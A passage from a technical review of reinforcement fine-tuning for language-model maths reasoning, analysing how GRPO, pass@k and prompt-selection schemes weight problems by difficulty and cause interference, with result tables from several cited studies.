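| 250 | 69.19% | 85.01% | −0.154 |
| 375 | 68.46% | 85.03% | −0.133 |
| 500 | 67.67% | 85.45% | −0.246 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.40 percentage points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.49. Pass@1 fell by 0.28 points over the first 125 steps and 0.79 over the last 125, so the decline sped up as the cosine became more negative. The cosine came from all 500 held-out problems and all trainable parameters, so it is better evidence than the measurement on filtered problems.

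Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the negative cosine. Barakat and colleagues estimated both gradients from the same responses, so a prompt's sampling error enters both with a positive weight, which should push the cosine up. The noise still makes the size of the conflict uncertain, especially because the hard problems, which dominate the pass@8 gradient, have few correct responses.

Barakat and colleagues report no matching runs trained on pass@1, so some of the fall in pass@1 could have come from something other than the prompt weights, such as the learning rate. The experiment also covers only one small model, one type of task and one value of k. Training all the parameters instead of LoRA matrices could produce more or less interference.

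Walder and Karkhanis had made the missing comparison a year earlier, using larger models. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics for several values of k and tested each trained model on MATH.

| Trained for | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@8 | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.24% | 37.08% | 51.15% | 55.41% |
| k = 2 | 21.46% | 39.59% | 49.72% | 57.23% |
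| k = 4 | 21.25% | 41.71% | 49.18% | 58.47% |
| k = 8 | 20.69% | 42.62% | 48.63% | 59.04% |

In both models, each increase in k came with lower pass@1 and higher pass@8. Some of the drops in pass@1 are within the reported error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, but the order is the same in both models. The table compares separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run, so training for k = 8 may have raised pass@1 above its starting value, but by less than training for k = 1 did. A smaller gain would be a drawback of the pass@8 objective, but not proxy drift.

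Neither experiment shows that the trade-off is inevitable. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k during training improved both measures, and that training for a larger k restarted learning on hard tasks where pass@1 training had stalled. Training on hard prompts can also improve performance on an easy one when their gradients align. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the pass@k weights or reducing them on conflicting prompts, but leave testing both ideas to future work.

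### The objective that GRPO follows

GRPO also weights prompts by difficulty, though its designers did not intend this. The weights come from dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1 when the group is large enough for its success rate to equal p. A correct response gets √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, a correct response has an advantage of 3 and a wrong one has −1/3.

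The gap between these two advantages is the prompt weight. Raising p(x) moves probability from wrong responses to correct ones, so the expected update is ∇p(x) times the gap:

√((1 − p)/p) + √(p/(1 − p)) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

The function with this slope is 2·arcsin(√p), which Davis and Recht derive as GRPO's objective for a single prompt in the idealised case of a very large group. GRPO therefore raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p(x)) over the training prompts, not average accuracy. Many programs add a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant brings the objective closer to average accuracy.

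The GRPO weight is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time, about 3.3 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and about 10 at 1% and 99%. Unlike pass@k, GRPO gives extra weight to nearly mastered problems as well as to very hard ones. If the gradients of easy problems tend to align with the average gradient, as Barakat and colleagues found, this extra weight on easy problems counteracts overall drift.

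Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate the effect using recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the total gradient that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Most of the gradient still came from problems of medium difficulty, because a small step changes the success probability on very easy or very hard problems only a little.

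Real training uses small groups, often 8 or 16 responses, which weakens the weighting further. For a very hard problem, a group of eight usually contains no correct response and so contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the average update from a group of any size. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight provides only 54% of the gradient that a very large group would.

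*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In these groups, the average advantage of a correct response is too small for hard prompts and too large for easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the ideal advantage of a correct response is 3, but the advantage computed from a group of eight is at most √7, or about 2.65. Its average is about 2.09, according to a formula in *MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

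These limits on the advantage also limit the prompt weights. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, the weight in groups of eight ranges from about 1.86 at a success rate of 50% to about 2.65 near 0% and 100%, so no prompt can have more than about 1.43 times the weight of another. In groups of 16, the largest possible ratio is about 2.

Small groups therefore make it hard for GRPO's weights to cause overall drift. The full objective falls at first order only if the negative agreement scores outweigh the positive ones after weighting. With a maximum ratio of 1.43, this requires the unweighted negative scores to add up to at least 70% of the positive ones. With groups of 16, they must add up to about half. For A, B and C they add up to only 37.5%, so GRPO with groups of either size could not lower the average accuracy on these prompts, whatever their success probabilities. Pass@k has no maximum ratio,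 because its weight can come arbitrarily close to zero on easy prompts.

### The same three prompts under different objectives

The table applies these weights to the example, with success probabilities of 0.8 for A and B and 0.1 for C. It includes rejection sampling, which trains only on correct responses. With eight sampled responses, its weight is (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p, from the formula Davis and Recht derive. The changes are first-order estimates in percentage points for a step size of 0.1, with the weights scaled to 1 for A and B.

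| Objective | Weight on C | A and B, each | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | +3.3 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 1.10 | +3.0 | −2.1 | +1.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1.33 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Pass@2 | 4.5 | −8.3 | +12.1 | −1.5 |
| Rejection sampling, eight responses | 4.56 | −8.5 | +12.3 | −1.6 |

GRPO gives C more weight than pass@1 does, but not enough to stop C from losing accuracy. The result is partial drift on C, slightly milder than under pass@1. Pass@2 and rejection sampling reverse this outcome and cause overall drift. Rejection sampling weights hard prompts about as strongly as pass@2 does because it averages over the correct responses, so a single correct answer to a hard problem counts as much as all the correct answers to an easy one combined.

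### Whether GRPO's weights alone cause overall drift

Isolating the effect of GRPO's weights would take two sets of runs that differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation. If the weights caused overall drift, average accuracy on the reference prompts would fall only in the runs that divide. The experiments that compare the two versions have not found this.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes closest to the required test. It trained a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and changed GRPO's normalisation choices step by step. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 52.6% after 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of each response, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The larger improvement over standard GRPO, 1.8 points, is close to the 1.5-point gap between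 the two Dr. GRPO runs, so chance could account for it. Accuracy was still changing in every variant, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect in longer training.

*AlphaBet* (2026) found that the division causes a different kind of harm. It trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with a graded reward that depends on the probability the model reports. Runs that divided by the standard deviation had progressively worse forecasting scores than otherwise identical runs without the division, though the accuracy of the model's top choice was about the same. The model became overconfident because, after the division, reporting its actual probability estimate no longer earned the highest expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division changes how much each prompt counts, but a correct answer is still the best response to every prompt.

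Bay and Yearick ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated prompts and found that it improved the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. They model each prompt as a single number that sets its success probability. The simulation confirms how GRPO weights prompts by difficulty, but it cannot show drift because a training step on one prompt has no effect on the others.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse GRPO and several of its variants and identify three features, besides the prompt weights, that pull GRPO away from the reward it is meant to maximise. An experiment on the prompt weights would have to hold these features fixed.

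Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so short responses have more influence on opening words that several responses share. If every response had equal weight, the positive and negative advantages would cancel on an opening shared by the whole group. With division by length, when short responses are correct, the update favours openings that lead to short answers, whether or not brevity helps. Length can also affect how much a whole prompt counts. If hard problems draw longer responses, dividing by length offsets some of the extra weight they get from dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO's arcsine objective does not include this effect.

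Fontana and colleagues also show that multiplying every reward by the same constant makes almost no difference under AdamW when there is no KL penalty, because the optimiser's own scaling cancels the constant. GRPO's prompt weights can still cause harm, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt and AdamW cannot cancel it with one common factor.

Their third result is that momentum can carry a policy past the limit that clipping was meant to enforce. When training reuses a batch for several updates, clipping can remove the reward gradient, but AdamW's running average of past gradients keeps moving the parameters in the old direction. This makes steps larger than intended, which could worsen interference between prompts, but Fontana and colleagues did not measure success on other prompts.

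The case against GRPO's weights is therefore mostly theoretical, and the theory predicts a modest effect for small groups. GRPO can still cause drift through the developer's choice of prompts, or because training lowers the objective on some prompts even when all prompts are weighted equally.

### Choosing prompts by difficulty

A training program can also create prompt weights through its choice of prompts. Whether it does so depends on when it makes the choice.

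Dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, discards the groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. In expectation, this leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged, even though prompts of middling difficulty are the most likely to be kept. The discarded groups would have contributed a reward gradient of zero, and refilling the batch multiplies every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor.

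With groups of eight, about 57% of C's groups survive, compared with 83% of A's, so C appears 0.68 times as often as A in the refilled batch. But a surviving group from C has 1.61 times the weight of one from A, because it always contains at least one of C's rare correct answers. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.61 gives 1.10, the same ratio as without discarding.

Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would be all correct or all wrong. Refilling would then lengthen the average reward gradient by a common factor of about 1.8 without changing its expected direction, and AdamW largely cancels the extra length. The equality fails if training includes a KL penalty, which acts on unanimous groups too, so discarding them removes part of the restraint on the policy. It also fails if a prompt is removed permanently after one unanimous group, which changes the weights because the prompt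 can no longer contribute if its success rate later falls.

Choosing prompts before sampling does change the weights, even in expectation. Ren and colleagues describe several methods that keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt and pick the prompts closest to a target difficulty, usually a medium one. This avoids generating responses that dynamic sampling would throw away, but it also skips many prompts that would have produced both right and wrong answers, and so a gradient. A prompt's effective weight is then its GRPO weight multiplied by how often the method picks it.

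Selection can raise this weight well beyond the limits that group size places on GRPO. In the three-prompt example with groups of eight, average accuracy starts to fall if the program draws C more than about 2.4 times as often as A or B. A program that targets a success rate near 10% could easily do that. One that targets 50% would draw A and B more often, since their 80% success rate is closer to the target than C's 10%, and C would lose more accuracy than under uniform sampling. Dividing each prompt's gradient by its chance of being drawn would restore the original weights, as long as every prompt has some chance, but it would also make the updates noisier and give up some of the intended emphasis.

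The published results for difficulty-based selection are mostly favourable. Ren and colleagues combined selection with a less noisy estimate of the advantage and tested it on mathematics, planning and visual geometry with five models. Their method beat ordinary GRPO and improved average accuracy by up to 2.45 points over the strongest competing selection method. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it matched dynamic sampling with 80% fewer sampled responses. These gains are evidence against overall drift on these benchmarks, but average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on the problems that the selector skips.

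## Training easy and hard problems together

With equal weights on every prompt, small training steps raise average accuracy but can still lower accuracy on particular prompts. Hard problems are at a disadvantage in such a mixture because the model learns mostly from its correct answers, and it gives few correct answers to hard problems. Accuracy on them may rise more slowly than if the model trained only on them, stop rising, or fall, and only a fall is drift.

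### How ray interference works

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace long plateaus in reinforcement learning to a combination of two conditions that do little harm separately. The first is that tasks share parameters and have conflicting gradients. The second is that the learner gathers its own data, so it learns little about tasks it rarely succeeds at.

Their smallest example has two tasks, each a choice between two answers. The success probabilities are

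p₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Each task has one parameter of its own, and they share θ₃. Raising θ₃ helps task 1 and hurts task 2. Write u for p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success probability of 50% and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. The gradients are then u₁·(1, 0, 1) and u₂·(0, 1, −1), and the cosine between them is always −0.5. Under small steps along the gradient of p₁ + p₂, the two probabilities change at these rates:

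rate for p₁ = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

rate for p₂ = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

The first term is the gain from a task's own gradient, and the second is the loss from the other task's gradient. Performance on task 2 therefore falls whenever u₁ is more than twice u₂. The table shows how both tasks change under these equations, starting from 50% on task 1 and 10% on task 2.

| Moment | Task 1 | Task 2 | Rate for task 1 | Rate for task 2 |
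|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | +0.103 | −0.006 |
| Task 2 at its lowest | 81% | 8.3% | +0.035 | 0 |
| Slowest overall progress | 90% | 10% | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| Task 2 catching up | 90% | 50% | −0.006 | +0.103 |

Task 1's gradient dominates at first and lowers task 2's success rate. As task 1 nears mastery, its gradient fades and task 2 begins to recover, but slowly, because it has so few successes. At the slowest point, overall progress is about a sixth as fast as at the start. More unequal starting success rates make this much worse. If they are 50% and 1%, task 2 falls to about 0.07%, and progress at the slowest point is roughly 80,000 times slower than at the start.

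The plateau lies near a point where one task is at 100% and the other at 0%. Both gradients vanish there, even though the average is only 50%. If the tasks share no parameters, training on one can't lower the other, and far fewer learning paths pass close to that point. Supervised training on the right answers removes the plateau, even though the cosine is still −0.5. It follows the gradient of log p, which replaces the factor p(1 − p) with 1 − p, so a failing task gets the strongest signal instead of the weakest.

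Task 2's early decline is temporary, and it is partial drift because the average keeps rising. The plateau that follows isn't drift, because both tasks are still improving slowly.

GRPO's prompt weights reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. With very large groups, they turn the factor p(1 − p) into its square root. The signal at a 1% success rate is then 20% of its value at a 50% success rate, compared with 4% without the weights, and it is still zero when the success rate is zero.

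Schaul and colleagues found that with eight conflicting tasks, the later ones were usually learned one at a time, after plateaus that grew exponentially longer. They warn that choosing tasks by recent progress strengthens this effect, which is a concern for some methods that select prompts by difficulty. But they note that many complex reinforcement-learning systems show no such plateaus, perhaps because tasks also help one another.

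### One hard problem with an easy one

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for the same effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on a single hard mathematics problem, alone or with one easy problem. The easy problem was either closely related to the hard one or unrelated, judging by how similar their texts were. Before training, the related and unrelated problems were about equally easy for the model.

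When the model trained on the hard problem alone, the reward often stayed at zero until it found a correct answer by chance, and then rose quickly. When the model also trained on the unrelated easy problem, the reward on that problem rose rapidly while the reward on the hard one stagnated. The model still learned the hard problem eventually, but much later than when it trained on that problem alone.

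The result for the related problem is unclear because Qu and colleagues contradict themselves. In the main text, they report slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but in the caption to the learning curves, they report that learning took many more steps. The delay from the unrelated problem is clearer, though it comes from one pair of problems, and the timing of the first correct answer depends heavily on luck.

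Their own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue from there. For each hard problem, they test several openings of increasing length and use the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. They then train on equal numbers of guided and unguided copies of the problem. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text. In the two-problem experiment, guidance sped up learning on the unguided hard problem.

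Guidance acts on the second of Schaul and colleagues' conditions, the link between success and learning. Gradients may still conflict, but the hard problem now produces some reward from the start. Other attempts to encourage exploration did not help. Rewarding more varied output and loosening the clipping limit made the model's word choices increasingly random without making many more problems solvable, and training on pass@k gave worse results on hard problems as k rose.

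### Mixtures of several hundred problems

Qu and colleagues then trained on 256 hard problems, each of which the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some runs added 256 or about 1,000 easy problems. Before training, the model solved the easy problems in the set of 256 around 30% of the time. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are sets of competition problems outside the training data.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
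|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| Hard only | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% | 37.19% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |
| Hard with guidance | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| Hard with guidance + 256 easy | 14.32% | 38.93% | 58.75% | 38.12% |
| Hard with guidance + 1,000 easy | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |

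Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.55% to 2.24%, and guidance brought it back to 13.98%. Part of the drop may come from less practice on hard problems rather than from interference. Hard problems make up a fifth of the larger mixture, and Qu and colleagues list a single batch size and number of steps for their runs. If those settings applied throughout, each hard problem came up about a fifth as often as in hard-only training. Guided copies also increase hard problems' share of the mixture, so the recovery may partly come from extra practice.

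The learning curves are better evidence of interference. With 256 easy problems in the mixture, pass@32 on the hard set rose faster at first than in hard-only training, then levelled off lower. Less practice on hard problems would have slowed progress from the start, so it doesn't explain this pattern.

### Stagnation and decline

None of these mixtures caused drift on the hard problems. Every run ended with higher pass@1 and pass@16 on the hard set than the base model, though the mixed runs without guidance gained less than hard-only training did. However, the experiment could hardly have detected drift, because the base model's success rate on these problems was only 0.57%, which left little room for a decline.

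Stagnation can also have causes other than interference. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Across three small models, 16.7% to 30.2% of these problems were still below 10% at the end of training in each of three runs, even though the model had found correct answers to them during training.

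Some problems may have resisted training because correct answers to them were too rare. To test this, Chen and colleagues made every group of eight responses contain exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. The resistant problems still lagged behind the other hard problems. Training on the resistant problems alone, with groups of 64 responses, didn't close the gap either. This is evidence against ray interference as the cause, because removing the other problems should have removed the competition between them and the resistant ones.

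The gradients of the resistant problems were less similar to those of other problems and even to one another. Low similarity is different from conflict, so training on the rest of the set would help the resistant problems little but also harm them little. Their correct answers also tended to contain poor reasoning, according to scores from another language model, so reinforcing those answers may have taught little of general use.

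Some of the resistant problems improved suddenly when training continued for much longer, but accuracy on the validation problems, which were outside the training set, dropped at the same time. The improvement therefore looks more like memorisation than learning.

Counting changes in both directions can help separate stagnation from decline. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) samples 64 responses per problem at different checkpoints, then counts the problems that go from no correct answers to at least one and the problems that go from at least one to none. A problem that stagnates at no correct answers appears in neither count, while a problem that got worse can appear in the second.

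But chance produces many of these changes. A problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 47% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Between two independent measurements, it has a 25% chance of appearing to become solvable and a 25% chance of appearing to become unsolvable. Losses are evidence of decline only if there are more than chance would produce. Small declines on problems the model often solves don't show up in the counts.

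### Training on the full set or on hard problems only

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* attributes slow progress on hard problems to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned early. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the MATH training problems. After a first training run, the researchers discarded problems the trained model never solved and grouped the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained separate models on the groups.

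Easier groups tended to produce longer gradients, as the link between gradient length and success probability would suggest. Easier problems would therefore contribute more to the update in a mixed batch. The study did not measure whether their gradients conflict with those of hard problems.

The table shows pass@128 on three held-out test sets, with 512 training steps for the Qwen models.

| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
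|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
| Full set | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |
| Hard problems only | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |
| Easy problems only | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 61.01% | 51.37% | 91.30% |
| Full set | 50.36% | 51.04% | 83.4% |
| Hard problems only | 57.8% | 51.61% | 89.1% |

Training on the full set lowered pass@128 in all six comparisons, by as much as 10.65 points. The larger drops suggest partial drift on some of the test problems, probably ones the model rarely solved before training. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.5%, pass@128 on that problem falls from about 92% to 47%, while average accuracy barely changes.

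*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* concludes that hard problems expand what a model can solve, but the table only weakly supports this. For Qwen, hard-only training changed pass@128 by +1.10, −0.93 and +0.20 points, the last of which equals one problem in 500. For Llama, pass@128 fell on two of the three test sets. The researchers ran each configuration once and report no error bars. The results do support the narrower conclusion that hard-only training preserved pass@128 better than training on the full set. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise links falling pass@k to training that concentrates on problems the model already solves often.

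The study also found that, for four publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning, a straight-line approximation around the starting model closely reproduced the trained model's output probabilities. The KL divergence between the approximation and the trained model was at most 0.125, compared with more than 12 for two models after supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test on one model, the inner products between the gradients of its outputs also changed little. If these results are typical, gradients that conflict at the start of training may keep conflicting, though their lengths still change with the success probabilities.

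### The cost of leaving easy problems out

Training on hard problems alone is slow. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, the reward rose quickly on the full set but hardly at all on the hardest groups of problems, and longer training helped little. The sorting method exaggerates the contrast, because problems counted as hard if the model still had a low success rate on them after the first training run. But training would be slow even without that selection, because most groups of responses to a hard problem provide no reward gradient.

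Training on easy problems also teaches skills that help outside the hard set. Adding 1,000 easy problems to Qu and colleagues' unguided runs raised AIME accuracy from 49.58% to 61.88% and HMMT accuracy from 31.04% to 37.03%. A developer who cares about competition problems in general would prefer the mixture, despite its poor results on the hard set.

Easy problems can help with hard ones if there are enough problems of intermediate difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, without scheduling them by difficulty. When the lengths were closely spaced, the models learned the short multiplications first, which helped them learn the longer ones. When there were large gaps between lengths, the models made no progress on the longer multiplications for a long time, and never improved on some of them.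 Qu and colleagues' smaller mixture had such a gap, between problems with a success rate of about 30% and problems that the model had never solved. Their plateau may therefore be due to the lack of intermediate problems as well as to interference.

The order of problems can also affect how quickly a model learns. *GanitLLM* (2026) trained models on Bengali mathematics problems, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard. Final accuracy was nearly the same, but one model reached its best checkpoint after 600 steps with sorting and 2,300 without. The smallest model took 1,300 steps with sorting and 7,300 without. The exact ratios are uncertain because the position of the peak can shift a lot when accuracy is almost flat. *RLVE* (2025) generates new problems throughout training and adapts their difficulty to the model's current ability.

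Training without easy problems can also cause drift on them. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, the forgetting described earlier lowered average accuracy on MATH-500 as hard-only training continued from 512 to 2,048 steps. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a small network that classified handwritten digits. They first trained the network on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it with GRPO on mostly rare digits. Pass@k rose at first, then fell as errors on the common digits increased. A network that started from random parameters did not show this decline, presumably because it had no earlier skill to lose.

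## Maths training that loses correct solutions to other problems

Reinforcement fine-tuning on mathematics usually raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt. But given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the model often solves fewer problems than it did before training. Yue and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in April 2025. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (October 2025), Nguyen, La and colleagues attribute it to negative interference, in which training on some problems makes the model less likely to solve others.

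### Measuring the effect outside the batch

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems. They trained each model for 500 steps without a KL penalty, sampling eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step. Each run therefore used about 32,000 prompts, less than one pass through the collection, so heavy repetition of the same problems can't explain the lost solutions.

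Before training, they had the base model answer every training prompt four times. This probing set let them check how an update changed the model's behaviour on prompts outside the current batch. To first order, a step on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of response y′ to another prompt x′ by

η · A(x, y) · ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y′ | x′)⟩

where A is the advantage. Computing these inner products for a large model is very expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability directly and summarised them in two ways:

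- The signed measure is the average change in the log-probability of the base model's correct answers. A negative value means that the update made those answers less likely.
- The squared measure is the average squared change over all the base model's answers, right or wrong. It gives the strength of the disturbance, whatever its direction.

As training went on, the squared measure grew and the signed measure fell. Average pass@1 on four test sets rose, while pass@256 dropped below the base model's level after about 300 steps. The trends were similar in all three models.

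A fall in the signed measure does not show that the model has become worse at any problem. For a single prompt, compare the trained model with the base model. The average log-probability of the base model's correct answers changes by

log(p_new / p_old) − D

where D is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over correct answers. D is never negative, and it grows when the model settles on one correct solution at the expense of the others. Suppose the base model gives two correct solutions a probability of 20% each, and training changes these to 78% and 2%. Success doubles from 40% to 80%, but the average log-probability of the two solutions falls by 0.47.

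The probing set also provides little information about hard problems. With four responses per prompt, a problem that the base model solves 60% of the time yields 2.4 correct answers on average, compared with 0.04 for a problem it solves 1% of the time. The signed measure therefore mostly reflects old solutions to problems that the base model already solved fairly often.

### Why sampling favours solutions that are already likely

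The gradient of the expected reward contains one term for each possible response:

A(y) · π(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The factor π(y) appears because the model learns from its own samples. It rarely samples an unlikely correct solution, so that solution has little influence on the average update. Supervised training on given answers does not have this factor.

Suppose a model gives one correct solution to a problem a probability of 80%, another correct solution 10%, and a wrong one 10%, and that training can adjust each solution's score separately. To first order, a policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the more likely correct solution by 1.9 percentage points and lowers that of the other correct solution by 0.5. In a toy problem with 50 possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that ten steps of supervised training on two correct answers made them equally likely, whereas the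 policy gradient favoured the one that started with the higher probability.

Penalising wrong answers can also make unlikely correct solutions even less likely. When an update lowers the probability of one wrong answer, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely alternative, even if that is wrong too.

Within one problem, however, this narrowing does not reduce success. In the example above, the total probability of a correct answer still rises by 1.5 points. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, prove a related result for the policy that exactly maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model solves a prompt with probability Q, this policy solves it with probability

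aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

Because a is greater than 1, accuracy can't fall on any prompt that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With β = 0.5, a success rate of 1% becomes 6.9%. Ni and colleagues use the formula to argue that GRPO can't discover solutions that the base model never produces. The formula also implies that any fall in a prompt's success rate comes from something it leaves out, such as shared parameters or the small number of responses sampled in practice.

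Nguyen and colleagues point to shared parameters as the cause. They describe a "winner-take-all" feedback loop, similar to ray interference, in which updates on problems that the base model often solves make correct answers to harder problems less likely, and the harder problems then provide even less training signal.

The reward function allows another explanation. A correct answer in the required box earned 1, a wrong answer in the box −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong but four have a boxed answer, those four get an advantage of about +0.94. GRPO then reinforces wrong answers to that problem, with no interference from other prompts. With rewards of only 0 and 1, all eight responses would score 0 and contribute nothing.

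### Clipping inside and outside the batch

Clipping applies only to sampled responses, so it doesn't limit how much an update can change token probabilities in answers to other prompts. Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens whose probability moved outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the old value. The count stayed stable in the training batch but grew steadily in the probing set.

This result fits the expectation that clipping doesn't protect other prompts, but it is a poor test of clipping. The number of prompts per batch equalled the number per update, so each batch was presumably used for only one update, where clipping has no effect. The stability within the batch would then be due to small steps.

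Part of the growth outside the batch may also come from the age of the probing set. Its tokens were chosen by the base model and become less likely as the model changes, whereas the training batch contains tokens that the current model has just chosen, most of which have high probability. Unlikely tokens change by a larger factor. If an update adds 0.2 to a token's score before the scores are converted to probabilities, a probability of 99% is multiplied by only 1.002, while a probability of 1% is multiplied by 1.22, which counts as a violation. The squared measure could grow for the same reason, even if updates interfered no more strongly than before.

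### Coverage on the test sets, and the SELF method

Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, a method that makes two changes to GRPO. For each prompt, the model first produces its greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step. If that answer is correct, training skips the prompt. This gives the easier prompts zero weight in the objective.

The other change is a penalty based on the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base model's responses. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the current model's responses, so a solution that the current model has stopped producing has almost no effect on it. If a solution's probability falls from 5% to 0.05%, the solution contributes about 0.23 to the forward KL and only about −0.002 to the reverse KL.

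The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Large k" means 102 attempts on the two AIME competitions, 250 on MATH-500 and 256 on Minerva.

| Test set | Pass@1: base | GRPO | SELF | Large k: base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.94% | 27.95% | 25.81% | 81.83% | 84.77% | 89.62% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.97% | 14.13% | 14.62% | 67.57% | 58.60% | 72.00% |
| MATH-500 | 59.71% | 80.36% | 79.82% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
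| Minerva | 11.60% | 29.40% | 30.42% | 66.91% | 60.66% | 71.70% |

Across the three models and four test sets, GRPO raised pass@1 in all 12 comparisons and lowered large-k coverage in ten. Coverage did not fall for the 7B model on AIME 2024 or the Llama model on Minerva. SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all 12 comparisons and than the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in seven, by at most 2.1 points.

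AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have only 30 problems each, so the 7B model's nine-point drop on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than three problems, and its gain on AIME 2024 to about one. The drop on MATH-500 is smaller in percentage points but amounts to 16 of the 500 problems.

The largest drop in pass@102, from 48.22% to 25.28% for Llama on AIME 2025, is doubtful because the base figure is too high for the reported base pass@1 of 0.32%. Pass@102 can't exceed 102 times pass@1, so it should be at most about 33%, unless the two figures come from different samples.

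SELF skips easy prompts and adds a forward-KL penalty, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the results don't show which one helped. Skipping easy prompts may account for most of the improvement, since the penalty's coefficient is only 0.0001, but this is a guess because the penalty's effect also depends on the size of its gradient.

The most concrete explanation of how a loss might happen comes from the Minerva test set. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Before training, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems and on three of the test sets, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training the models almost stopped writing code, so training on one set of problems nearly eliminated the method that worked better on another. Even so, the 7B model's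 average accuracy on Minerva more than doubled, so the switch can have lowered its accuracy on only some of the problems.

### What the fall in coverage proves

Average accuracy rose on every test set, so none of these results is overall drift when pass@1 is the full objective. If the measurements are accurate, though, they imply partial drift. On any one problem, pass@k rises and falls with pass@1, so average pass@k over a fixed set of problems can fall only if the success probability falls on at least one of them.

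The model did not train on the test problems, so only updates on other prompts could have changed its success on them. Any drop therefore counts almost automatically as interference in this broad sense. It is harder to establish whether updates on easy problems caused the drop, as the winner-take-all account requires.

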